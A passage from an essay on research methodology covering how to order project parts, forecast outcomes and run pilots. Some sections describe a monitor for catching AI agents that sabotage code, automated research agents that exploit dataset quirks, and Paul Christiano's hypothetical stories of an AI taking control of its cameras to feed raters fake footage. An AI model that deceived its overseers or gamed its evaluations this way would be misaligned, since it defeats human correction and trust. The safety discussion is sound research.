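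The planning fallacy distorts the schedule more than the order of the parts. If every part takes 1.6 times as long as predicted, all the failure ratios fall by the same factor and the best order stays the same. Overruns make the order worse only when some parts overrun much more than others, as unfamiliar ones probably do.

### Estimating chances

Steinhardt aims for less precision with success probabilities, sorting them only into coarse "buckets". One reason to expect them to be less accurate than time estimates is that feedback comes more slowly. A researcher is *calibrated* if, for example, about 80% of the parts they give a 0.8 chance succeed. Someone who says 0.8 when the true probability is 0.7 would need to record about 60 such parts to clearly distinguish the error from luck. That takes two and a half years at two parts a month, whereas a researcher can log 60 small tasks within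 a few weeks.

Evidence on how well researchers judge ideas in advance is discouraging. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for new ways of prompting language models, 19 written by experts and 24 by a language model. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each idea, and 58 reviewers then scored the results without knowing where the ideas came from. Reviewers in an earlier study had scored the same ideas when they were only proposals.

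The early scores hardly predicted the later ones. For effectiveness, the correlation was 0.17 among the language model's ideas and 0.02 among the experts' (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none). The average effectiveness score fell from 6.0 to 4.1 out of 10 for the language model's ideas and stayed at about 4.8 for the experts'.

With so few ideas, a correlation would have to be above about 0.4 to be distinguishable from chance, so the study could have missed a moderate ability to predict. Each score also averages only a few opinions, which weakens any correlation.

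Si and colleagues found from the reviewers' comments that those who judged proposals often assumed the method would work. A researcher can avoid this mistake by writing down separately how likely an idea is to work and how good it would be if it did. The proposal reviewers also rarely considered practical demands. Six of the language model's ideas called for human evaluations that the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money.

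Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked experts the narrower question of which of two published ideas with the same goal, judged from their descriptions, had performed better on a set of benchmarks. The team recruited 25 researchers in natural language processing and assigned five to each of 45 pairs. The majority chose correctly 48.9% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Accuracy rose to 60% when the team counted only the best forecaster on each topic, whom they picked afterwards using results on the same pairs.

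With a sample of 45 pairs, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 64%. The experts also spent an average of only nine minutes on each pair and judged other people's ideas from summaries. Researchers know more about their own projects, though they also have more reason to be hopeful about them. Choosing the better of two published methods may also be harder than judging whether one part of a project will work at all. The result is still a good reason not to trust a quick impression of which idea is better.

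### Whether language models predict better

Wen and colleagues also trained a language model, GPT-4.1, on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding papers. It chose correctly on 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Its answer counted as correct only if it picked the right idea both times when shown the pair in each order. The experts answered only once. A model that guessed at random each time would score only 25% under this rule, so the comparison if anything understates the system's lead over the experts.

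Published papers seldom present new methods that lose to old ones, so published pairs may be easier to judge than the ideas on a researcher's list. On 33 unpublished ideas, each paired with an existing method, the system was right 21 times (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the evidence is weakest for unpublished ideas, which are the ones researchers most need to judge.

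Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a much smaller model on results from public leaderboards. It scored 77.1% under the same strict rule, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, which had no such training. However, the training and test ideas came from the same leaderboards and periods, so the test did not involve forecasting future work. On 705 newer pairs from outside language processing, every model tested scored below 50%. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, report 61.5% accuracy in comparing pairs of machine learning solutions when the models were also given a checked analysis of the data.

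These studies test predictions of which of two ideas is better, but a researcher often wants to know how much one change will help. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested whether five recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, could predict this. Language models had proposed 288 changes to programs for eight small machine learning tasks, with half of the changes designed to make the score worse. The five models were given the program, its score and the change, and predicted the new score.

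Opus 5.5 did best. It correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, but its predictions accounted for only about half of the variation in the outcomes (R² = 0.49). All five models underestimated large effects. One change made a dog-breed classifier's regularisation ten times stronger (regularisation penalises large weights to prevent overfitting). GPT-6 Astra had proposed it as a change that would lower the score, and Opus 5.5 predicted a large loss, but the score improved substantially.

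The 82% may overstate how easy forecasting is for a researcher, because researchers rarely propose changes meant to make things worse. Of the changes that GPT-6 Astra proposed as improvements, 62% improved the score, compared with 52% for Kimi K3, the weakest proposer. Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so chance variation in training accounts for some of the errors. Their runs lasted at most 15 minutes, and predictions might be better or worse for larger experiments.

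Records of past experiments seem to help predict the results of new ones. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), which draws on over 2,600 experimental records from nine research settings, reports that knowledge from earlier experiments in a setting raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results there by 0.27. Adding such knowledge could improve the ranking more than switching to another model or letting the model reason for longer. This evidence is about models, not people, but it supports the same remedy as reference class forecasting, which is to consult past outcomes.

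Ranking is also easier than predicting exact results. In *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), Foster, Al Omari and colleagues found language models unreliable at forecasting absolute scores, so they had the models rank candidate experiments for a research agent instead. Using the ranking to choose among 15 candidates gave the agent an average benchmark score of 0.711, compared with 0.684 for choosing at random. Researchers deciding the order in which to tackle the parts of a project also need only a ranking, and many sets of inaccurate estimates still produce the correct order.

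### What a wrong estimate costs

Suppose that part 1 should go first, but the researcher starts with part 2. Subtracting the two expected times gives the time lost, where r1 and r2 are the true failure ratios:

(t2 + p2 × t1) − (t1 + p1 × t2) = t1 × t2 × (r1 − r2)

Putting two parts with similar ratios in the wrong order therefore adds little time, unless both are long. In the three-part project, the researcher gave the 2-day measure a success probability of 0.7 and did it before the 5-day training method and the 10-day data set. If the measure's true probability is 0.9, its failure ratio is 0.05 per day, below the training method's 0.10. The chosen order then takes 2 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.45 × 10 = 11.0 days on average. The best order, with the training method first, takes 5 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 10 = 10.5 days, so the error of 0.2 in the estimate adds half a day on average.

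The same error can waste much more time when one part is long. Suppose a project has a 20-day part with a success probability of 0.7 and a 1-day part whose success probability the researcher estimates at 0.99. The estimated failure ratios are 0.015 and 0.01 per day, so the long part goes first and the project takes 20.7 days on average. If the quick part's true probability is 0.79, starting with it would take only 1 + 0.79 × 20 = 16.8 days on average, so the error adds 3.9 days. If the true probability is 0.3, starting with the quick part would take 7 days on average, and the error adds 13.7.

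In general, an error in one part's success probability can add to the project's expected time by at most the size of the error multiplied by the length of the other part. In the last example, an error of 0.2 could add at most 0.2 × 20 = 4 days, and it added nearly that much. The probabilities most worth rechecking are therefore those of quick parts that the researcher plans to leave until after long ones, especially if the researcher called them "almost certain" out of habit rather than judgment.

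Coarse buckets are good enough for most purposes, because if both probabilities are right to within 0.1, putting two parts in the wrong order adds at most a tenth of their combined length to the expected time.

Errors in time estimates can also waste days. Suppose the researcher in the three-part project believes that the data set will take 1 day instead of 10. Its failure ratio then appears to be 0.2 per day, the highest of the three, so the researcher starts with it. If they carry on until it is finished, the expected total is 14.4 days, compared with 9.0 for the best order.

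But the researcher can notice a mistake about time as soon as the predicted time has passed. If the researcher stops after that first day, realises that 9 more days remain, and turns to the measure and then the training method, the expected total is 1 + 2 + 0.7 × 5 + 0.35 × 9 = 9.65 days. The error then adds 0.65 days instead of 5.4. Logging predicted times is useful even if the predictions are poor, because the researcher can see when a part overruns and reconsider the order.

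A wrong estimate of the chance of success gives no such warning, and it can also lead a researcher to start a project that isn't worth starting. If a project's chance of success is 0.33 rather than 0.59, reordering its parts can't make up the difference.

### When parts depend on each other

The failure ratios treat the parts as independent, but parts often depend on the same assumption. Suppose a measure and a training method each have a 0.5 chance of working, and both work if a model represents some concept in a simple way and fail otherwise.

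With only these two parts, the dependence doesn't affect the best order. The expected time is still t1 + p1 × t2 if part 1 goes first, or t2 + p2 × t1 if part 2 does, and neither formula uses the chance that both succeed. Dependence can make sorting by failure ratio give the wrong order only when there are three or more parts.

Suppose the measure takes 2 days and the training method 4, and the project also needs an independent data set that takes 5 days and also has a 0.5 chance of success. The failure ratios are 0.25, 0.125 and 0.10 per day. Doing the tasks in order of these ratios, highest first, takes 2 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5 days on average. But once the measure has worked, the training method is certain to work, so it can be left until last. Doing the data set second reduces the average to 2 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 4 = 5.5 days.

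A natural fix is to recalculate the ratios after each success, using conditional probabilities. This gives the best order here, but not always. For example, a project might have three parts that take a day each and 20 equally likely situations. Part A fails in six of the situations, B in five and C in a different five. A shares three of its failures with B and the other three with C. Recalculating puts A first, and the project then takes 2.3 days on average, compared with 2.25 for doing B, then C, then A.

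Finding the best order for dependent parts is NP-complete, but Ünlüyurt describes a fast method whose expected cost is at most four times the lowest possible. For a project with a handful of parts, a computer can compare every order, so that guarantee is too loose to be much use. Supplying the conditional probabilities is harder, since even ten parts that can each succeed or fail have 1,024 possible combinations of outcomes. Looking for one or two assumptions that several parts share is more realistic. If a shared assumption can be checked separately, the researcher can list it as its own part, and the remaining parts may then be close to independent.

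### When only a range is known

A researcher may be willing to give only a range for a probability, such as 0.7 to 0.9. In *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing*, Tan and Nagarajan (2026) look for the fixed order of tests with the lowest worst-case expected cost when each probability could be anywhere in its range. In their problem, at least k of n independent tests must pass. A project whose parts must all succeed is the case where k = n.

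Whatever the order, such a project takes longest on average when every part's success probability is at the top of its range, because the later work is then most likely to go ahead. To guard against this worst case, the researcher should calculate the failure ratios from the most optimistic probabilities. If the measure in the three-part project has a range of 0.7 to 0.9, this means starting with the training method. The project then takes at most 10.5 days on average, compared with up to 11.0 if the measure goes first.

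This is an odd thing to guard against, because the project takes longest when it is going well. Using an average probability is usually more sensible. Expected time is linear in each probability, so a researcher who finds 0.7 and 0.9 equally likely can use 0.8, as long as their doubts about different parts are unrelated. At 0.8, both orders take 10 days on average, so the researcher can pick either.

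The worst case is harder to find when only some of the tests must pass, for example when a study needs three working measures out of five. Testing tends to end early if the probabilities of passing are high, because enough tests pass, or if they are low, because too many fail. The worst case may therefore lie in between. If all the tests cost the same, Tan and Nagarajan's algorithm quickly finds an order whose worst-case cost is at most twice that of the best fixed order. When costs differ, the guarantee weakens as the probability ranges extend closer to 0 or 1.

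## Testing cheaply whether a part can work

When an estimate is too uncertain to act on, a researcher can often improve it with a *pilot*, a small, imperfect test of whether a part can work. Steinhardt thinks this saves even more time than ordering the parts well, so he advises de-risking all the parts, as far as is feasible, before carrying any of them out.

"Research as a Stochastic Decision Process" gives the example of a project that needs a dataset and then a model. Building the dataset is the slower part, because the researcher must find disk space, parse the files and add other sources such as lists of nouns and verbs. Instead of building it all first, the researcher can take a sample of a few thousand examples, read several by hand and compute some summary statistics. The researcher may also be able to use the same sample for a first attempt at the model, which would test both parts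 before either is finished.

The pattern fits the ordering rule, since a pilot is also a piece of work that can end the project. Suppose a part takes 10 days and works with probability 0.5, so its failure ratio is 0.05 per day. If the part fails a one-day pilot 45% of the time, the pilot's ratio is 0.45 per day, so the pilot comes first under the rule. This comparison treats the pilot's result as final, although pilots can be wrong.

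### What a pilot is worth

A pilot gives a *false pass* when an infeasible part passes it, and the researcher then wastes time on that part. It gives a *false alarm* when a feasible part fails it, and the researcher then gives up something that would have worked.

Suppose a part takes t days and works with probability p, and success is worth V days of the researcher's time. Without a pilot, the expected gain from doing the part is

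p × V − t

Now add a pilot that takes c days. A feasible part passes it with probability a, and an infeasible part passes with probability b. If the researcher goes ahead only after a pass, the expected gain is

p × a × V − (p × a + (1 − p) × b) × t − c

The expression in brackets is the total chance of a pass, and so the chance of spending t days on the part.

Suppose the part takes 10 days, has a 0.5 probability of working, and is worth 30 days if it works. Without a pilot, the expected gain is 0.5 × 30 − 10 = 5 days. A one-day pilot that passes 90% of parts that would work and 20% of those that wouldn't raises the gain to 0.45 × 30 − 0.55 × 10 − 1 = 7 days. If it instead passes 70% of parts that wouldn't work, the gain is 0.45 × 30 − 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 4.5 days, so the pilot isn't worth running.

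Subtracting the first formula from the second gives the value of the pilot itself:

(1 − p) × (1 − b) × t − p × (1 − a) × (V − t) − c

The pilot saves t days when it exposes an infeasible part, loses V − t days when it raises a false alarm, and always takes c days to run. In the example, the expected net saving is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 days. The pilot is not worthwhile if it passes more than 60% of infeasible cases. Before subtracting its running time, even a perfect pilot would save an average of only 0.5 × 10 = 5 days, so no pilot of this part should take longer than that.

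False alarms do more harm as success becomes more valuable. If success is worth 100 days instead of 30, the gain is 40 days without the pilot and 38.5 with it. After a failed pilot, the part still has a 0.05/0.45 = 0.11 chance of working, so trying it is worth 11 days on average and takes 10. The researcher should therefore go ahead whatever the pilot shows, and running it wastes a day.

Pilots can also make it worth trying a part that is unlikely to work. If the part has only a 0.3 chance of working and success is again worth 30 days, doing it without a pilot loses a day on average. With the first pilot, the expected gain is 0.27 × 30 − 0.41 × 10 − 1 = 3 days. Steinhardt similarly writes that being able to rule out ideas systematically lets a researcher try ones that will probably fail.

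With long shots, though, most passes may be false. If one idea in ten is feasible, the same pilot passes 9% of all ideas correctly and 18% wrongly, so only a third of the ideas that pass can work. Doctors have the same problem when they screen for rare diseases, and the medical paper *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* recommends repeating the test. If the two tests are independent, a second pass raises the chance that the idea is feasible from 33% to 69%. But rerunning a training experiment with a new random seed only guards against luck. An idea that passed because the test data were too easy will probably pass again.

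The advice to "de-risk all the parts" is too broad if a part is nearly certain to work. For a 10-day part with a 0.95 chance of success and no other work before it, a perfect pilot saves only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 days on average. The pilot is more useful if the part has to come at the end of a long project. With 30 days of other work before the part, an early pilot could save up to 0.05 × (30 + 10) = 2 days on average.

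### Whether people choose informative tests

In *Decision-Making in Research Tasks with Sequential Testing*, Pfeiffer, Rand and Dreber (2009) gave 212 people, mostly students, an artificial research problem. Three genes activated one another in a chain, and participants had to work out which of the six possible orders was correct. In each of seven rounds, they could choose two genes and test whether one activated the other. The tests gave a false positive 12% of the time when there was no effect, and a false negative 30% of the time when there was one. After a positive result for A activating B, for example, the most likely orders are ABC and CAB. The most informative next test is whether B activates C or whether C activates A, because either test helps distinguish between those two orders.

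Participants found the correct order in 64% of 440 tasks. Pfeiffer and colleagues compared the evidence participants gathered with the evidence gathered by two computer simulations, one that picked tests at random and one that always picked the most informative test. In most versions of the experiment, participants did better than the first simulation but worse than the second. They often, but not always, chose the most informative test. They did no better than random choice when two people picked tests independently and a third decided which result to pass on.

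Knowing the tests' error rates didn't help. Participants working alone solved 60% of their tasks when they knew the rates and 70% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Pfeiffer and colleagues suspect that people use simple rules of thumb because the full calculation is too complicated. A researcher with a rough idea of a pilot's error rates may therefore need to write out the calculation, as above, to benefit from them.

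The experiment leaves out two things that make de-risking difficult. Every test took one round, so participants never had to weigh how informative a test was against how long it took. They also chose from a fixed list of six tests, while researchers usually have to invent their own.

### Ways of testing a part

Reading a small sample of data, as in Steinhardt's example, works well for finding common faults but not rare ones. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 20 has a 99% chance of including at least one bad label. But if a fault affects one example in a thousand, a sample of 50 has only a 5% chance of including a case, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000 examples. The sample has to be random, because the first few thousand lines of a file may all come from one source.

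For a system with several components, Steinhardt recommends measuring a *ceiling*, an upper bound on how well the system could perform. The researcher replaces a difficult component with a version that uses information the real one wouldn't have, such as the test answers. Suppose a team wants to build a monitor that catches AI agents sabotaging code. One component summarises what the agent did and another rates how suspicious the summary is. A good summariser is hard to build, so the team first writes the summaries by hand, knowing which runs contain sabotage. If the monitor still misses most of the sabotage, a better summariser is unlikely to fix the problem.

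A high ceiling is much weaker evidence, because a real summariser might leave out the one suspicious line that the team knew to include. Steinhardt warns that cheating on a component can be counterproductive if that component is the main source of uncertainty. When this is true of the summariser, the team should build it and cheat on everything else.

A *baseline* is a simple or off-the-shelf method that quickly gives a lower bound on performance. Suppose a plain prompt to a language model catches 80% of the sabotage, and the monitor with handwritten summaries catches 84%. The summariser can then add about four points at most, and the team might reasonably drop it. Steinhardt notes that complicated methods often do worse than simple baselines. The comparison is misleading when the researcher has spent weeks tuning the new method and ten minutes on the baseline, since the extra tuning alone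 could explain the new method's lead.

A slow solution is sometimes easier to write than a fast one. For example, a researcher might want a quick way to estimate which training examples cause some behaviour in a model. The brute-force method is to retrain a small model many times, leaving out a different group of examples each time. If no group makes any difference, there would be little for a quick method to estimate. If some do, the researcher can compare the fast method's output with the slow results, which Steinhardt points out helps with debugging. But a working brute-force version is no evidence that a fast one exists, so it's a poor pilot if the main uncertainty is whether a fast version is possible. It's also a poor pilot if each slow run holds up the rest of the work.

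Theorists can try a simplified instance of the problem, which may suggest an approach or rule one out. The nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) did this when it wanted to estimate how often a neural network will produce a rare output. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, the team moved to simpler networks with random weights. A simplified instance misleads when it leaves out the feature that makes the real problem hard. Random networks, for example, lack the structure that training creates.

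Before trying to prove a claim, a researcher can run a simulation to see whether it looks true. If the claim is about an algorithm, the researcher can just run the algorithm. Simulations can also show how a random process behaves in the long run, or search small cases for a counterexample. But a claim can hold in every small case tested and fail in larger ones. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, up to any limit above 1, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors (counting repeats). This holds for every limit up to 906,150,256 and fails at the next number.

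A theorist who finds a counterexample to the main claim has to give up or make stronger assumptions. Steinhardt finds two subtler uses of counterexamples more common. If the plan is to prove a claim through an intermediate step, a counterexample to that step rules out the plan, though the claim may still be true. A counterexample can also rule out an argument that would prove something false as well as the intended claim. For example, someone might try to prove that every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum, using only the fact that the function is continuous. But a continuous function can have a shallow dip next to a deeper one, so the argument must be wrong even though the claim is true. The test misleads if the theorist abandons the whole approach when a small change to the argument would avoid the counterexample.

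Tools built later are better targeted, and waiting also reduces the risk of building them for a project that fails. Suppose a set of scripts takes 3 days to write and would save half a day on each of 12 later experiments (invented numbers). If the project has a 0.4 chance of passing its pilots, writing the scripts first saves 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 days on average, less than the 3 days spent writing them. Once the pilots have passed, the scripts save the full 6 days. Writing them first makes sense only if they would also speed up the pilots or if other projects will use them.

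### From small models to large ones

Machine learning researchers usually pilot an idea by training a smaller model. The main weakness is that the result may not hold for a large one. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often such results fail to hold when researchers choose training data. They trained 1,050 language models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters (the numbers that a network adjusts during training). For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that produced better small models also produced better models at the largest size.

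Comparing datasets using models with 150 million parameters identified the better one in about 80% of pairs, with roughly 2% of the computing power. None of eight methods of extrapolating from several model sizes did better with the same amount of computing. However, the largest models in the study were less than seven times the size of the 150-million-parameter ones and far smaller than leading commercial models. If the pilot in the worked example were also wrong 20% of the time in each direction, the expected gain would be 0.4 × 30 − 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 6 days, one day more than without the pilot.

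The pilot's accuracy also depended heavily on what the researchers measured. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, tiny models could predict the winner with about 100,000 times less computing power. But on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, only unfinished runs of the full-size models were useful. Magnusson and colleagues found that it often helped to measure the probability a small model gave to the right answer, instead of whether it chose that answer, because a small model may be improving long before it starts getting questions right.

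A pilot is useless if it never gets far enough for a good idea to show an effect. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, notes that on some benchmarks models do no better than chance until they have had a lot of training. A small model would fail such a benchmark even if the idea being tested was good.

Poor settings are another cause of false alarms. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) randomly chose *hyperparameters*, the settings such as the learning rate that a researcher fixes before training, and counted how many choices came close to the best result. For the smallest models, with 4 million parameters, 7.9% did, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million. A researcher who tries four random settings therefore has a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smallest model and 73% for the larger one.

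This matters especially for *scaling laws*, formulas that predict how error falls as a model grows. Lourie and colleagues could not see a law among their small models when they tried 4 settings per size. The law was visible with 64 settings and accurate with 256. That many runs may still take little compute, because the smallest models train in under an hour on one graphics processor.

Lourie and colleagues then tried their method on whether a transformer (the standard design for language models) should normalise its internal signals before or after each processing step, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. Their runs, on models of up to 134 million parameters, favoured normalising before, which is now the usual practice. But the researchers already knew the answer, and their extrapolation was less clear than their measurements. When they let the two designs have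 different lowest possible errors, normalising after appeared to win at sizes larger than they had tested, but when they assumed the same lowest error for both, normalising before stayed ahead. They trust the law close to the data, but advise against choosing a design only because its predicted error is lower far beyond the data. They also limit their method to changes in the model, because changing the training data breaks the link between a model's error and its abilities.

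A small pilot can't show by itself whether its result will hold at a larger scale. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) describes a case in which researchers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with 1,000 times less computing power, but still argues that such predictability must be checked with further experiments at a larger scale.

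In 2026, Anthropic reported on its automated researchers, AI agents that ran their own experiments to find better ways to train models on an alignment task. All of these experiments used open models with 0.5 or 4 billion parameters, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes trying the most effective method on the company's own Claude Sonnet 4 model with its production training system. The method failed there, with an improvement of only half a point that was not statistically significant.

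Size may not have been the reason, because the model family and the training system changed at the same time. The Decoder reports that Anthropic suspects the cause was how the production model expresses its preferences. The company tested only one simple evaluation method. It also acknowledges that its agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and datasets they work with, which would produce false passes even without a change of size. When Anthropic tried two of the methods on new mathematics and coding data, they only partly carried over.

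A pilot on a large model can also be cheap if it uses little data. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, from August 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 looked for ways to correct the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It tried over 50 solutions in 60 hours. The best needed only about 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of what Anthropic calls the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The figures are Anthropic's own, but a gain on an early version of the production model requires much less extrapolation than a gain on a small model. A researcher who can't afford to train a model that large could at least run the pilot at two smaller sizes, and be suspicious of an effect that shrinks as the model grows.

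### Searching for a case that breaks the idea

In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano (2021) describes doing alignment research by searching for counterexamples. He wants to prevent what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI system strategically deceives people and resists correction. Whether most proposed methods would work depends on facts about neural networks that nobody knows yet. Christiano instead looks for a training algorithm that produces competitive systems and for which he can't think of any plausible story of egregious misalignment. He alternates between proposing an algorithm and trying to think of a story in which it fails.

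In the first of Christiano's three examples, an AI system learns to predict what its cameras will show after each possible action, people rate the predicted videos, and the system chooses plans that they would rate highly. In his failure story, the system understands the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan that quietly takes control of the cameras and shows fake footage that looks better than any real outcome.

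The second algorithm gives the raters AI assistants that point out consequences the raters would miss. In the failure story, the system has found its model of the world through a search too large to split into pieces that assistants could do. The model covers events out of the cameras' view, such as what code a computer is running, but the raters can't access this information, so they can't tell whether a good-looking plan involves hacking the cameras.

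The third, *imitative generalisation*, searches for a model of the world that people can understand with help and use to predict the same videos. Here Christiano imagines a system that simulates the world atom by atom. People would need all of those low-level facts to predict the videos as well as the system does. Adding the facts people care about would complicate the model without improving its predictions, so the search would tend to leave those facts out.

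Christiano then found a contradiction in this last story, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes that computer. He found no such flaw in a revised story with a less detailed but still alien model, so he went back to improving the algorithm. He checks counterexamples too, by adding detail until a story either contradicts something he knows or seems likely to be consistent.

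As a pilot, the method takes very little work, since thinking of one failure is often easier than finding out how an algorithm behaves in practice. It also produces many false alarms by design, because an algorithm that fails in a strange imaginary case might work on every network that anybody actually trains. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, asked how Christiano decides that a story is compelling enough to abandon an algorithm. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until something shows otherwise, which is a low bar. Rejecting a working algorithm because of a false alarm could be a great loss, since such an algorithm would be extremely valuable. His rejections aren't final, though, which limits the loss. When he runs out of algorithms, he re-examines the stories and may add an assumption about the world that rules some of them out.

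An idea can also pass when it shouldn't, because failing to think of a story may only show a lack of imagination. At best, Christiano hopes for convincing arguments for safety and some years of failed attempts to find a flaw. He doesn't expect a proof, and he accepts that experiments could still reveal unforeseen problems. He also thinks there may be a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights are coming, so he wants theoretical and practical work to go on in parallel.

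Many people tell Christiano that the task is impossible, since any algorithm must fail under some conditions. He thinks there is a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that seems to work, though he admits that this estimate rests largely on optimistic intuitions. He adds that a clear account of why the problem is unsolvable would be useful too. Others object that real networks won't simulate atoms or follow neat logical rules. He replies that a method that fails for simple kinds of thinking is unlikely to work for complicated ones. He concedes most to the objection that a "plausible story" is much vaguer than the worst cases computer scientists normally study, because a theorist can completely specify a graph but not a story about the world. He points out that modern cryptography also began with informal stories about how somebody might learn a secret, and only later arrived at exact definitions.

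One commenter disputed the intuition behind the odds. The post had originally called egregious misalignment an extreme and somewhat strange failure that should be avoidable. The commenter argued that it is the default result of optimising hard for almost anything, and that nobody can yet sketch code that would avoid it. Christiano changed the wording but kept his view, comparing the problem to insecure software, where attacks are common but careful design should be able to prevent them. They disagree about whether a solution is likely to be possible when nobody knows how to build one, and Christiano's method can't settle that until it succeeds or produces an impossibility argument.

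ARC's research has since become narrower and more mathematical. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by a staff member who speaks only for himself, describes the aim as estimating from a network's weights how often it would behave catastrophically, then training it until that estimate is very low. The brute-force method is to run the network on many random inputs and count the failures, but this can easily miss rare behaviour. If 100 random inputs produce no failures, the true failure rate could plausibly still be 3%.

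ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that, for any network design, some method that reads the weights does at least as well as random sampling, the brute-force standard to beat, on average over networks with random weights. ARC already has such a method for estimating the average output of a simple type of network. ARC's *Competing with sampling* says that an explanation of a network may be as large as the network and incomprehensible to people, as long as an algorithm can use it. ARC has also opened a public contest to improve its estimates for random networks.

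ARC still uses Christiano's way of working on one hard case. Most cryptographers believe that *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of scrambling programs, is possible. If two programs of the same length always give the same outputs, nobody can feasibly tell which of them a scrambled version came from. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in this way, no method that studied only the finished weights would be safe in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch the network throughout training and record structure as it forms.

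Christiano has returned to ARC as executive director, and in *Returning to ARC* (2026) he calls the agenda an ambitious bet. The agenda is still far from meeting the standard he set in 2021. The staff member writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem about the structure that training creates, and would regard continued failure on toy examples as a "huge red flag". A related idea, detecting when a network gives a good answer for the wrong reasons, is not yet a precise conjecture that anybody could try to disprove.

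## What a failed attempt shows about an approach

A failed experiment tests one way of carrying out an idea, but the researcher usually wants to know whether the idea itself can work. An *approach* is a general way of reaching a goal, such as using data augmentation (training a model on altered copies of its examples) to help the model generalise. An *implementation* is one way of carrying out the approach, such as rotating each photograph by up to 15 degrees. There are many ways to augment data, so one failure leaves most of the approach untested.

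Steinhardt pictures the possibilities as a search tree that branches at every step. A plan with three steps and ten options for each has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations, but if the researcher can solve each step separately, 30 trials cover every option. Steinhardt says these numbers are only illustrative, but he finds that steps usually affect each other, so the larger number is more realistic.

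Knowing why an attempt failed can remove much of this difference. Suppose exactly one of the 1,000 combinations works. If the researcher learns only whether each attempt succeeded, they may need all 1,000 attempts. If they also learn which step went wrong first, they need at most 28, because they get past the first step by the tenth attempt and past each later step within nine more.

Steinhardt asks why each failure happened. The answer may show that similar attempts would fail for the same reason, or that a modified version could avoid the problem. He also prefers to rule out whole approaches instead of single implementations. One of his examples is the moment generating function, which summarises a probability distribution and helps mathematicians show that extreme values are rare. He would ask whether this function can give enough control over the distribution at all before asking whether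 a particular bound on it works.

### How far a failure should lower the estimate

Call an approach *sound* if it can reach the goal when carried out in the right way. Suppose an approach is sound with probability 0.3, and that each implementation of a sound approach works with probability 0.1 (these and the other numbers in the worked examples are invented). An unsound approach always fails. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the approach is sound after n independent failures is

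0.3 × 0.9^n / (0.3 × 0.9^n + 0.7)

| Failed implementations | Chance that the approach is sound | Chance that the next implementation works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.028 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

One failure barely lowers the estimated probability that the approach is sound, since most implementations would fail even if it were. Steinhardt uses a more extreme figure, describing a failed experiment as a test of perhaps 0.1% of an approach's possible implementations. If only one implementation in 1,000 works when the approach is sound, a failure lowers the estimate from 0.3 to 0.2998.

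A failure is much more informative if the implementation was good. If the implementation had a 0.9 probability of working given a sound approach, its failure lowers the probability that the approach is sound from 0.3 to 0.04, about as much as 22 failures of the weaker kind. Few researchers can be that confident in a first version. Still, it's useful to estimate before an experiment how likely the version is to work if the idea is right, because a hasty version may take a week and leave the researcher about as uncertain as before.

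Finding the cause of a failure can change the estimate even more. Suppose the researcher investigates the first failure and becomes 90% sure that its cause would defeat every implementation. If they treat the remaining 10% as the chance that it was an ordinary failure, the probability that the approach is sound falls to 0.1 × 0.28, or about 0.03. Without knowing the causes, they would need about 26 independent failures to reach the same estimate. If the cause is instead a bug that would have ruined the experiment whether or not the approach was sound, the estimate should return to 0.3, because the experiment did not test the approach.

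Ten attempts by one researcher are rarely independent, since they tend to share code, data and habits. Suppose there is an even chance that something in the shared setup would make every attempt fail, and that without this fault each implementation of a sound approach works with probability 0.2. If the approach is sound, the first attempt still has a 0.1 chance of working, as before. But ten failures now lower the estimated probability that the approach is sound only to 0.19, compared with 0.13 for independent attempts. More failures with the same setup can never lower it below about 0.18, because a faulty setup would also explain them. After several failures, a researcher learns more by changing what the attempts have in common than by trying another small variation.

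Similar failures do help narrow down the possible causes, because they have features in common. Steinhardt says he spent months on approaches that shared a flaw, though within a couple of weeks he had all the data he needed to notice it.

### What it takes to rule an approach out

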